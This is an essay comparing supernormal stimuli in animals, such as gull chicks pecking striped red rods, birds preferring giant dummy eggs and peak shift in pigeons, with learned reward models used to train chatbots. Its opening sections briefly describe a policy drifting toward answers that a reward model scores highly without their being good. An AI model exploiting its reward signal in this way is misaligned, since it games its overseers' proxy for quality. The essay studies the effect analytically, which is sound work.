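# Supernormal Stimuli in Animals and What They Show About Learned Reward Models

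## What a supernormal stimulus is and what a reward model does

A supernormal stimulus is an object, usually artificial or exaggerated, that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object the response evolved for. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen named the effect in the mid-twentieth century, and biologists have since reported it in fish, birds, insects and humans. Engineers who train AI systems see what looks like a similar effect. They build a neural network, the reward model, to score another system's answers by how much people would like them, and that system can then drift towards answers that score highly without being good. Whether the two effects have a common cause depends on how the animal and the reward model came to respond as they do, and on who or what supplies the objects they respond to.

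### Sign stimuli

Tinbergen defined ethology in 1963 as "the biological study of behaviour". Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010), in *Tinbergen's four questions and contemporary behavioral biology*, add that he wanted to show how close it was to the rest of biology. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, lists the four kinds of question Tinbergen had in mind about a piece of behaviour: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. Work on supernormal stimuli began with causes. Researchers wanted to know which of the things in front of an animal set off its response, and they usually found out by building dummies, leaving features out and comparing the responses.

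The male three-spined stickleback, a small fish that turns red underneath in spring, attacks other males that enter its territory. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes putting models into more than 20 occupied territories. Models with a red underside drew much fiercer attacks than models coloured silver like a fish out of season, and the exact shape mattered little, if at all. David Lack found much the same in English robins. A robin holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers and ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Tinbergen called the red belly and the red breast "sign stimuli". A sign stimulus is the feature, or small set of features, of a natural object that sets off a particular response.

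A sign stimulus can involve more than colour. A stickleback model with a red back was far less effective than one with a red belly, so the cue is red in a particular place. Each sign stimulus is also tied to a single response. The female stickleback follows a red fish to the nest, but she lays her eggs after a series of thrusts against her body, and thrusts from a glass rod work as well as the male's. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour, yet they strongly prefer yellow and blue when looking for food. Tinbergen used the term "releasing mechanism" for whatever in the nervous system responds to sign stimuli, and he concluded that it is specific to a reaction rather than to an object.

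That is a good reason to talk about detectors instead of whole animals. A detector is any evolved or trained system that turns an input into a response strength or a score, and one butterfly has several.

How a detector combines its cues also matters. The grayling's pursuit depends on how dark the passing object is, how it moves and how near it is. A pale model that glided drew few chases, and the experimenters could improve it equally well by painting it dark or making it flutter. Tinbergen compared this to a reservoir into which all the cues pour, where only the level affects the response. He acknowledged that the analogy is loose, but it describes a detector that reduces a complicated object to one quantity, which doesn't show which cues produced it.

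### From sign stimulus to supernormal stimulus

*Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* defines supernormal stimuli as exaggerated versions of sign stimuli. None of the dummies described above was supernormal. The tuft of feathers draws a stronger response than a brown-breasted robin, which lacks the sign stimulus, but a supernormal dummy would have to draw a stronger response than a living bird with a red breast. The standard example of a supernormal stimulus is the giant egg. Some birds will sit on an oversized dummy egg rather than a normal one, even when the dummy is the wrong colour and shape.

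The comparison with the natural object has to be fair, because a highly motivated animal will respond to almost anything. Tinbergen cites a young corncrake that mated with the hand of Frau Heinroth, one of the ornithologists who had raised it in captivity. This does not show that a hand is a stronger stimulus than another corncrake. Tinbergen therefore wanted experimenters to compare responses to two objects, and to use animals whose motivation was not too high.

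A generalisation gradient is a curve showing how response strength changes as a stimulus moves away from the familiar one. An experimenter produces it by varying one feature in steps, such as the size of an egg, and plotting the response at each step. A stimulus is supernormal if it gets a stronger response than the natural object does. Psychologists draw the same curve for trained animals. A pigeon might get grain for pecking at a green light and nothing for pecking at a yellow one, in which case the rewarded green light is called S+ and the unrewarded yellow light S−. The strongest response can be to a stimulus other than S+. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed gradients from insects to humans and found that the shape depends on what the experimenter varies. Responses peak close to the familiar stimulus when a change only rearranges a fixed amount of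 stimulation on the sense organ, but they often keep rising well past it when the change makes the stimulus more intense, as with a brighter light.

### Classifiers, reward models and policies

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and scores each label on a fixed list. Its output is the label with the highest score. Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting the network's weights after each batch so that the correct labels score a little higher.

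A reward model scores text, usually a chatbot's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. A language model that can already answer questions produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person judges which are better. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Sometimes the judges also record how much better one answer is, but most developers discard that and keep only the winner and loser of each pair.

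So nobody has given any answer a score. The score comes from an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength *r*, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single score for a prompt and an answer together. The difference between two answers' scores determines how likely each is to be chosen. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

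*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard way to build a two-way classifier, so a reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs that engineers then use to score single answers. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would change none of the predicted choices. The scores also have no upper limit. Each label records which answer won but not why, so if the winners in the data tend to be longer as well as better, the comparisons alone may not separate length from quality.

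The winning answer roughly corresponds to S+ in animal training, and the losing answer to S−. The match is imperfect because a losing answer may still be good and may win its next comparison.

The policy is the system whose answers the reward model scores. In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training can run for thousands of batches or far more, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a frozen copy of the original policy. Engineers can also use the score without any training, by generating N answers and keeping only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, also favours answers that the reward model scores highly.

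The true value of a score is what the score is meant to stand for, such as what careful judges would prefer. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Animal detectors also have a true value: a gull's readiness to sit on an egg is useful only because eggs hatch. *Machine Love* (2023) separates the signal from its true value in a simulation whose agents have needs modelled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. The agents prefer certain locations that appeal to them more than ordinary ones but satisfy their need for belonging more slowly. The programmers built in that preference, so the simulation clarifies the distinction but is not evidence that living creatures behave this way.

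Reward models are no longer the only way to score a language model's answers. Lambert describes three methods for turning a raw language model into a useful one: one uses a reward model, one imitates good answers, and a newer one applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can check. Some developers prompt an ordinary language model to act as the judge. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes others who generate a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand, and reward the policy for meeting it. Reward models, prompted judges, rubrics and checking programs are all detectors in the sense used here, but a weakness that comes from training on pairs of answers need not appear in a program that checks arithmetic.

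### Exaggeration, mimicry and adversarial inputs

A supernormal stimulus exaggerates a cue that the detector already uses, such as the size of an egg or the redness of a belly. The response increases even though the exaggeration may make the stimulus look less like the natural object. Inputs that trigger a detector wrongly in other ways are not supernormal.

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal gains protection by resembling a dangerous one. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* tested birds on printed insects, including a series graded from a fly to the common wasp. In such a series, mimics improve as they get closer to the wasp, and a perfect mimic would get the same response as a wasp, but no stronger. Similarly, a forged egg that a bird cannot tell from its own would get the same response as a real one. The forgery can work even if the bird's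 detector has no flaw except limited resolution.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because it makes the detector err. Often it differs only slightly from an ordinary input. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives the example of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich after small alterations to the picture. The altered bus is neither an exaggerated ostrich nor a good copy of one. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, use the term more broadly to include nonsense patterns that a network labels as familiar objects. An input can be both exaggerated and adversarial, because "adversarial" describes how somebody arrived at the input, while exaggeration and mimicry describe how it relates to real objects.

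Artificial images that excite a network more than photographs do are hard to classify for this reason. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a network that predicts human brain activity. Its optimised image raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, to about four times the level that a portrait photograph produced. The paper calls this a super-stimulus, but cautions that the network is not treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The image is supernormal if judged by the response alone, but showing that it is an exaggerated face would require identifying which facial cues it exaggerates. A single portrait is also a weak comparison. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) uses a stricter one, reserving the name "super stimuli" for images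 that excite a unit of a network more than any picture in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In its worked example, the best photograph scored 40.55 and the optimised image 72.42.

### What would count as the same property

Finding an input that a detector scores higher than any natural object is, on its own, weak evidence of anything. Let *f* be the detector, N the set of natural objects and X the set of all possible inputs. Since X contains N, the highest value of *f* on X is at least its highest value on N, and it is strictly higher unless some natural object reaches the maximum. Almost any detector, whether in an animal's nervous system or a learned reward model, should therefore have supernormal stimuli. Where they lie and how hard they are to find is more informative.

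The effect of an exaggerated input depends partly on the detector, including which cues it uses, how it combines them, and whether its response is still rising at the edge of the range it has encountered. It also depends on who or what produces the inputs. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes an experiment with cichlids that shelter in the shells of dead snails. The fish were offered printed replicas, the most extreme of which were three standard deviations above the average shell. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference for the most exaggerated replica. (Such shells could plausibly occur in nature, so the replicas were not supernormal stimuli.) A dead snail gains nothing when a fish lives in its shell, so shells do not evolve in response to this preference, and shells that extreme are too rare for it to have much effect.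 Cuckoos over generations, a food company's recipes and a policy in training do change according to the response they get, so they can move toward the more extreme inputs that a detector favors.

An animal and a network share a property only if their errors on unfamiliar stimuli depend in the same way on the history that shaped each detector. Strong responses to strange objects are not enough. We can test for this dependence by changing the history. If training a bird with a rewarded stimulus (S+) and a smaller unrewarded one (S−) makes it favour stimuli larger than S+, a network trained on corresponding contrasts should err in the same direction, and both biases should weaken when the contrast is removed.

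The animal evidence covers both inherited and learned detectors, while a reward model is learned. Beer notes that critics attacked Tinbergen's assumption of innateness and that he largely gave way. The evidence is stronger for inheritance in the narrow sense that an animal responds to an object it has not met before. A stickleback reared alone responded to the red belly and the swollen abdomen just as other males did. Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that generalisation follows largely the same patterns whether a response is learned or inherited, and that supernormality does not differ in principle from the biases that discrimination training produces. If they are right, evidence from gull chicks is relevant to trained systems too.

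Tinbergen thought that learning made a large difference. He relied on Alfred Seitz's cichlid experiments, in which a male reared in isolation courted a silvery ball, while males reared in company courted only live females and refused every dummy. Experience had made the detector far more selective. Only one male was reared in isolation, and Tinbergen called his own evidence relatively scanty, but the result is a reason not to assume that every learned detector is crude.

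A reward model learns from examples, as Seitz's sociable males did, but in the standard recipe it stops learning before the policy's training begins. If the policy then finds the equivalent of a silvery ball, the reward model gets no new examples to correct its score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this offline setup, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from an online one in which people judge new answers during training. The online setup is closer to an animal that keeps learning.

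## Experiments with dummy eggs and model beaks, 1937 to 2009

Ground-nesting birds suited the early dummy experiments because an experimenter could swap an egg while the parent was away and watch how it responded when it returned. In *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, Noble and Lehrman list half a dozen such studies on two European gull species, all from the 1930s. Much of the early work measured how much an object could differ from a real egg and still pass as one. Tinbergen wrote that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will respond to all sorts of objects as if they were eggs, provided the objects are rounded, and that size and colour can vary within very wide limits. To show that a dummy is supernormal, the experimenter must also show that the bird prefers it to a real egg, because a bird that sits on a strange object may have nothing better to sit on.

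### Eggs and wings

In 1937 Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus reported that ringed plovers, small shorebirds that lay buff eggs with brown spots, favoured dummy eggs with a white background and bold black spots. In Tinbergen's better-known experiments, oystercatchers preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three, and a giant dummy to an egg of normal size. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, adds greylag geese and pied flycatchers to the list of birds with supernormal preferences for egg size or colour.

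The oystercatcher result is easier to interpret than the plover result because the giant dummy differs from a real egg in size. The plover's dummy differs in both its background and its spots. Contrast between the spots and the background is a plausible cue, but the plover's preference alone does not establish it.

These birds may have such loose standards because they seldom need strict ones. Noble and Lehrman cite Tinbergen's 1936 conclusion that terns returning to the nest rely on the look of their eggs far more than herring gulls or ringed plovers do. A bird that finds its nest by other cues will rarely meet an egg-shaped object there that isn't its own egg, so it loses little if it would also accept a giant one. This is a guess about how the birds' standards evolved, since the dummy experiments show only what they accept now.

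Experiments with moving models gave similar results in butterflies. In grayling experiments that Tinbergen and three colleagues published in 1942, males preferred dark paper models and responded more to a black one than to one in the brown of a real female. In 1958 Magnus published work on the silver-washed fritillary, whose males respond to the flashing pattern of the female's beating wings. He reproduced the pattern on a turning drum to control the flash rate. The males' interest kept rising well past the rate of a real wingbeat, and levelled off only near the point where a butterfly's eye can no longer separate one flash from the next.

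Flash rate is an intensity dimension, meaning that increasing it makes the sense organ respond more overall. The fritillary fits the pattern that Ghirlanda and Enquist found for such dimensions. Females can't flash faster than their wings can beat, so males have never lost a mate by preferring flashes faster than that.

### The red spot

A herring gull chick gets its first meals by pecking at its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. The bill is yellow with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Friedrich Goethe tested the patch in 1937 with two stuffed heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks he had taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought this proved that the patch mattered, but it left open whether the chicks were responding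 to the colour red or to the contrast with the yellow bill. He suggested trying other colours and moving the patch to the base of the bill.

In 1947, Tinbergen's group showed young chicks cardboard heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours in various positions. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, point out that Tinbergen published this result himself, in a Dutch natural history magazine in 1948. He later blamed the experiment's design, believing that the chicks had grown tired of the red-patched model because his group had presented it more often than any other. He adjusted the data to correct for this, and afterwards described an experiment that nobody had carried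 out, in which every model appeared equally often.

The discrepancy came to light because Leiden University still had a summary of the original data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford, and that they may have reached ten Cate in an old set of drawers. Ten Cate compared the summary with each of Tinbergen's published accounts. In an essay whose abstract Machteld reprints, he reports that successive versions differed more and more from the data about when and how the group did the experiment and what it found. A *Nature* news story, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), likened the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story".

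The drift didn't require a false statement. After 1953, Tinbergen wrote in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, an article for Dutch amateur naturalists, that model experiments had shown newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects when they beg. He referred readers to the same 1948 article. Chicks do peck at red objects (Goethe had seen them peck at cherries and red rubber soles), but he left out that they had pecked even more at black.

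Ten Cate and colleagues then did both experiments with replicas of the original models. Red did not rank first when they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen's group had, but it did when they showed every model equally often, and the other models stayed in the same order. Interest in the red model declined disproportionately when it was shown more often, as Tinbergen had supposed. They conclude that his corrected data match their own reasonably well.

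The preference for red still holds, and so does Tinbergen's explanation of why his data had failed to show it. But the 1947 experiment can't be used as evidence for the preference, because Tinbergen changed an unexpected result in the direction he expected, and readers of the later accounts had no way to tell. Ten Cate discusses the episode as a possible case of expectancy bias. Acronym Required's *Gulled?*, a blog post from 2009, asks whether the criticism is more than a complaint about shortcuts, given that the replication came out as Tinbergen said it would. However, the correction was not shown to be right until a new experiment was done some sixty years later.

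How often a chick pecks at a model depends on how often it has seen that model, so the same bill can rank first or below black depending on the presentation schedule. This does not directly affect the red rod result, which comes from a separate set of tests.

### The red rod

Tinbergen and his student Perdeck published their full study of begging in 1950. They showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads to find out which changes affected pecking. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective model was a slender red rod with no head, pointed at one end, with three white rings near the point.

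They used no statistical tests, as Ross-Smith notes, and for decades few people studied why the rod worked. Ross-Smith returned to the question between 2006 and 2008 on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, using chicks of the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the herring gull. For the main comparison, she hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that none had seen a parent, and tested them at an average age of 23 hours. Each chick saw three objects in random order, for 30 seconds each. The rod drew an average of 21.74 pecks, a flat card model of an adult's head in profile drew 17.13, and a card model of the head seen from below drew 16.23.

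The rod's lead of about 27% was highly significant, though perhaps smaller than its fame suggests. The rod was also compared with a piece of painted card, not with a living gull that moves, calls and brings food. Other tests in the thesis show that this difference can matter. Among chicks from the colony, which had already met their parents, heavier chicks pecked less than lighter ones at flat heads, but more at three-dimensional models and real heads.

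Ross-Smith also varied the rod itself, painting knitting needles in seven thicknesses and showing them to 54 chicks from the colony. The response went up and then down:

| Diameter of rod | Pecks per 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 13.30 |
| 3 mm | 18.61 |
| 4.5 mm | 18.60 |
| 10 mm | 16.13 |
| 12 mm | 15.66 |

The best diameter is about 3 to 4.5 mm. Every other rod drew a stronger response than the 1 mm one, and the 4.5 mm rod also drew a significantly stronger response than the two thickest. Thicker rods had wider, more widely spaced stripes, so the curve combines the effects of diameter and stripe pattern. Even so, it is a generalisation gradient with a peak in the middle, unlike the fritillary's response to flash rate. Thinness attracts chicks only up to a point, perhaps because they have trouble seeing or hitting a very thin target.

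The stripes had a larger effect. Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a card fork with two red arms, one plain and one with three white stripes. With stripes 3 mm wide, the striped arm drew 16.3 pecks and the plain arm 1.4. Arms with narrower stripes, wider stripes, or stripes along their whole length also drew far more pecks than the plain arm. Chicks showed no consistent preference between three stripes and many, so a few visible stripes seem to be enough.

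Other species respond differently. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) tested American laughing gull chicks with cardboard heads. A head with a very long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks a minute, and a normal head drew 26.8. The difference was not significant, but the result does not support the idea that a longer, thinner bill is supernormal for this species. According to Hailman, black-headed gull chicks also pecked no more at the long, thin bill than at a normal one. However, these results are for a long bill on a head rather than a striped rod, and Ross-Smith cites other studies as evidence of supernormal pecking in both species.

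Gull chicks respond to the size of the red spot much as oystercatchers respond to the size of eggs. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, used dummy heads with spots that varied only within the natural range of adults, and chicks pecked more at larger spots. They also swapped young between nests and found that chicks reared by mothers with large spots pecked harder. The response to an ordinary parental signal can thus depend on experience as well as inheritance.

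### Do the cues add up?

The rod lacks a head, an eye and a yellow bill. If chicks were matching what they saw against a picture of a gull, removing so much should have ruined the effect. Ethologists had a simpler account available, which Alfred Seitz had proposed in 1940 on the basis of his cichlids. The male cichlid attacks crude dummies as long as they have a large flat side, a glossy silver or blue colour and the species' jewel-like spots. Seitz's rule, or cue summation, states that separate features each add to the response, whether or not they occur together in nature. A dummy that lacks one feature can make up for it with more of another. In symbols, if *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the strengths of the cues and *w*₁, *w*₂ their weights, the response is

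R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rule makes supernormal stimuli easy to build. Because it adds the cues together, an experimenter can maximise the sum by setting each cue to its best level separately, and the formula has no penalty for combinations that no real animal has. If the cues multiplied instead, a chick that used the head as a cue would not respond to a rod with no head.

Tinbergen's sticklebacks fit the rule in one respect. A model in the head-down threat posture had more effect on a rival than a horizontal model did, whether or not its belly was red, so posture had a separate effect. The sticklebacks also show the rule's limits, because adding "red" and "fish" leaves out the requirement that the red be on the belly.

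Gerard Baerends, another of Tinbergen's pupils, looked for a way to measure how much weight gulls give to each feature of an egg. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 dummy eggs with different patterns and made others that were glass, square or gigantic. He and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The museum reports that size and shape mattered most to the gulls, while dots and colour mattered little. Ross-Smith, citing the monograph that Baerends and Rudolf Drent published in 1982, lists herring gulls among the birds with supernormal preferences for particular egg sizes and colours. Both can be true, because a feature with little weight can still decide between two eggs of the same size.

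Gulls roll stray eggs back into their nests, and Baerends and Drent used this habit to test their preferences. They placed two dummy eggs side by side on the nest rim and noted which one the gull retrieved first. A single choice shows only which dummy the gull prefers, not by how much, and it doesn't show even that very reliably, since a gull may favour one side of the nest whatever lies there. Using egg size as a common scale for measuring preference gets around these problems.

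When a gull favours the left, the experimenter puts out two eggs of the same standard pattern and enlarges the one on the right until the gull takes the two equally often. The difference in size then measures the side preference. Next, the experimenter replaces one of the standard eggs with a plain green egg and adjusts the size of the other until the two balance again. If, after allowing for the side preference, the green egg balances a standard egg one step larger than itself, its colour and lack of spots are together worth one step of size. Testing enough pairs this way places every dummy on a single scale.

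The scale also provides a test of Seitz's rule. Colour and size add if a change of colour is worth the same number of steps on small eggs as on large ones; otherwise they interact. Baerends and Drent concluded that the egg's features mostly add. The Bradley–Terry model derives a reward model's scores from choices in a comparable way. In both cases a score describes a preference among options, so an egg's score does not measure how strongly a gull would respond to that egg on its own.

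Ross-Smith studied the same question in gull chicks by testing four features of the rod: it is long, thin, red and striped. In one experiment, 22 incubator-hatched chicks saw the rod, the plain card head, and four versions of that head with a single feature added. In the other, 22 different chicks saw the rod, the same plain card head, and four heads that each had all but one of the features. The table gives, in pecks per 30 seconds, the gain from adding each feature to the plain head and the shortfall against the rod when a head had only the other three.

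| Feature | Gain when added | Shortfall when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Three white stripes | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Red bill | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Double length | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Thinness | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Both columns have the same order, with stripes mattering most and red next, although only stripes significantly raised the response on their own. In the adding experiment, the gains add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's actual lead of 10.50 over the plain head (20.91 against 10.41). Ross-Smith takes this as evidence of cue summation. She cites 1980s studies of laughing gulls and American herring gulls that reached the same conclusion about the features of a normal bill.

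The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Each difference between two models has a standard error of 1.44 pecks, and comparing the sum of four differences with a fifth raises the standard error to about 3.8 pecks. The experiment would therefore probably miss an interaction between the features of several pecks in either direction. Also, no chick saw a card head with all four features, and the rod only approximates one because it is round and has no head.

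The removal experiment raises a more serious problem. The rod drew 21.95 pecks and the plain head 20.09, a difference far from significant. The plain head was the same card profile that had drawn about half as many pecks from the other group of chicks. Adding three features to it should have raised the response in every case, but the long, thin, red bill without stripes drew 14.05 pecks, significantly fewer than the plain head.

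Ross-Smith offers two explanations. A model with several of the rod's features may already bring a chick's pecking close to its maximum, so that further features add little. Or seeing so many attractive models may have excited the chicks and made them peck harder at everything, including the plain head. Neither explains why the bill without stripes did worse than the plain head, since a ceiling would only limit high scores and excitement should have raised the scores of all the models.

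In the removal experiment, 62% of the pecks at the plain head hit the red spot, compared with 81% in the adding experiment. Most of the others were aimed at the eye, roughly six per trial, up from less than one. Over half of the plain head's unexpected gain therefore came from pecks at the eye, which has nothing to do with getting fed. Counting all pecks equally is thus a doubtful way to measure how well a model works as a bill.

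Hailman's laughing gull chicks depart from the rule in the opposite direction. A bill without a head drew 7.1 pecks a minute and a head without a bill drew 1.1, but the two together drew 19.2, more than twice the sum. These chicks came from nests and ranged from newly hatched to starting to grow flight feathers. The older ones had been fed by their parents many times and may have learned that a bill comes with a head. In contrast, Ross-Smith found that very young, incubator-hatched lesser black-backed gull chicks pecked about equally at heads with the features moved around or missing.

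Addition is thus a fair first approximation for eggs and for newly hatched chicks. It predicts which features of the rod matter, but not how many pecks a model will get, because that also depends on what else the chick has seen. Red lost its lead in Tinbergen's experiment for a similar reason. Choice tests such as the nest rim and the two-armed fork avoid part of the problem, since the animal is in the same state of excitement for both options.

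### Why a striped rod?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it. The chick crouches in the nest and looks up, and from below the bill seems narrow and the red spot long and thin. Hailman found the idea attractive and pointed out that a gull's bill is flattened from side to side, so a chick standing between its parent's legs would see a much thinner object than the profile on the card. On this account, the rod exaggerates a real view, and the response to it helps the chick get its first meal.

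Ross-Smith tested this explanation directly with a model of the head seen from below. If the explanation were right, the model should have drawn more pecks than the profile and fewer than the rod, but it drew slightly fewer than the profile. The chicks did aim better at it, missing the spot with 11% of pecks, compared with 19% for the profile, so the angle may help them find the target. The response to the rod also grew stronger over the first two days, whereas a response that serves the first feed should fade. And the white stripes, which matter most, do not appear on the bill of any large white-headed gull from any angle. Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the stripes as added contrast, which may be right but has little to do with seeing the bill from below.

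Perhaps the chicks take the rod for food. Parents of many gull species switch to small fish, worms and other soft prey when their young hatch, and Ross-Smith saw day-old chicks bring up ragworms, which are long, thin, reddish and ringed, like the rod. When she offered chicks a striped and an unstriped food together, they pecked the striped one first in 119 of 180 trials. In another test they pecked most often at discs of chicken the size of the parent's red spot, but they ate only 39% of the discs they pecked, compared with 71% of the worms. Ross-Smith also cites a 1981 study in which chicks called to model heads but stayed almost silent while pecking hard at rods, as if they did not take the rod for a parent.

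Some of her other results count against this explanation. A thin stick projecting from the tip of a model bill, where food might be, drew no more pecks in total than a bare bill, and far fewer than the rod. Chicks readily ate pasta hoops and short tubes, but fewer than half would eat even a centimetre of spaghetti, the longest and thinnest of the shapes. The chicks in the striped-food and worm tests looked newly hatched, but they came from nests, so a parent might already have fed them worms. Ross-Smith concludes that the chicks probably have inborn food preferences, but she could not establish a link between these and the rod.

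The response could also be an accident. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has argued that the rod happens to excite the chick's visual system more than a bill does, for no adaptive reason. If so, chicks have a hidden bias towards inputs that never occurred while the detector was being shaped, so the bias was never corrected. Such biases occur in other species. Female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males to which experimenters have added one. Ross-Smith's results cannot rule out this explanation for gull chicks, partly because it makes so few predictions that almost any preference without a known function would fit it.

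If herring gull chicks' preference for red is an accident, its cause would have to lie beyond the eye's sensitivity to colour. Delius and Thompson (1970), in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, let chicks one to three days old approach one of two lit panels, and varied the brightness of the colours. The chicks chose red over green in 69% to 81% of trials, and making the red ten times dimmer had no significant effect. A herring gull's eye is most sensitive to green and much less sensitive to deep red. If the chicks went to whatever stimulated the eye most, they would have preferred green, and dimming the red would have made it less attractive. Delius and Thompson suggest that the nervous system amplifies signals from the red and blue receptors more than signals from the green ones.

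This sets the chicks' preference for red apart from the fritillary's preference for fast flashes, which does seem to arise because fast flashes stimulate the sense organ more. In Thompson's earlier tests, the chicks liked blue as well as red, although no parent has a blue bill. Delius and Thompson could find no use for the blue preference in chicks, which supports the accidental view. They suggest that the preference may help adult gulls seek out the sea, but that it might even harm chicks hatched on a cliff above the water.

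Peak shift, in which training against an unrewarded stimulus moves the strongest response further away from it, could produce similar biases, but a chick fresh from an incubator has had no such training. If contrasts shaped its response to the rod, they did so over the history of the species. The rod's white rings are the hardest feature to explain this way. A giant egg exaggerates the size of a normal egg, but the rings don't exaggerate anything on the parent's bill, unless the chick's detector registers them simply as contrast, or as food.

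## Why training on contrasts favours exaggerated stimuli, 1937 to 2011

In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose which stimulus a pigeon is rewarded for (S+) and which goes unrewarded (S−), then test the bird on stimuli it has never seen. This is an advantage over studying a gull chick newly hatched in an incubator, whose training history nobody can look up. Psychologists who ran such experiments often found peak shift, in which the bird responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond S+, on the side away from S−. Ordinary learning can therefore produce a preference for an exaggerated object.

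### Spence's two gradients

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence published an explanation of the effect in 1937, more than twenty years before its best-known demonstration. Clark Hull developed the explanation in the 1940s. *Attention & Categorization*, a university textbook chapter, describes it in terms of two gradients. Rewarding a response to S+ creates a gradient of excitation, a tendency to respond that is strongest at S+ and weakens as stimuli become less like it. Withholding an expected reward at S− creates a gradient of inhibition, a tendency not to respond that is strongest at S− and weakens in the same way. Spence proposed that the response to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition.

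An invented example shows how the subtraction moves the peak. Suppose that the stimuli are coloured lights, and that both gradients are bell curves of equal height with a standard deviation of 20 nanometres (nm) of wavelength. The position of the peak then depends only on how far apart S+ and S− are:

| Distance between S+ and S− | Distance of the peak beyond S+ |
|---|---|
| 80 nm | 0 nm |
| 40 nm | 4 nm |
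| 20 nm | 11 nm |
| 10 nm | 15 nm |

The excitation curve is flat at its peak, S+, so a small step from there away from S− reduces excitation very little. If S− is nearby, the same step reduces inhibition considerably, and the net response rises. When S− is only 10 nm away, inhibition cancels most of the excitation around S+, and the net response peaks further from S−. The peak stays at S+ if S− is 80 nm away, because there is almost no inhibition at S+ to reduce.

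In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) explain the same effect by the elements that the two stimuli share. Each stimulus activates a range of elements in the animal's perception, and similar stimuli have many of these in common. The shared elements are active on both rewarded and unrewarded trials, so their link to the response stays weak. The elements that S+ activates much more than S− does form the strongest links, and a stimulus slightly beyond S+ activates these elements best.

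### Coloured lights, tones and noise

In a classic experiment published in 1959, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to a light of 550 nm and varied the unrewarded wavelength (S−). *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 1999) compares four of the resulting response gradients. The peak moved away from S−, and moved further when S− was closer to 550 nm. Training without a contrasting wavelength produced no shift.

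Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with S+ at 550 nm and S− at 574 nm, then tested some of them only with lights around S+, without showing S− again. These birds responded most at 538 and 544 nm, so the shift away from S− doesn't depend on seeing S− during the test.

Spence's subtraction also predicts that the weakest response will be to a stimulus beyond S−, on the side away from S+. This is hard to see in an ordinary experiment because a trained pigeon hardly pecks at S−, which leaves little room for a lower rate. In 1965 Norman Guttman addressed this by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths, 5 nm apart from 510 to 600 nm, which raised the rate of pecking across the whole range. He then trained six birds to tell 550 nm from 560 nm, with 550 nm as S+ for four of them and 560 nm for the other two. The average gradient had its low point beyond S−, although Ghirlanda and Enquist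 note that the lower limit of zero still affected the data somewhat.

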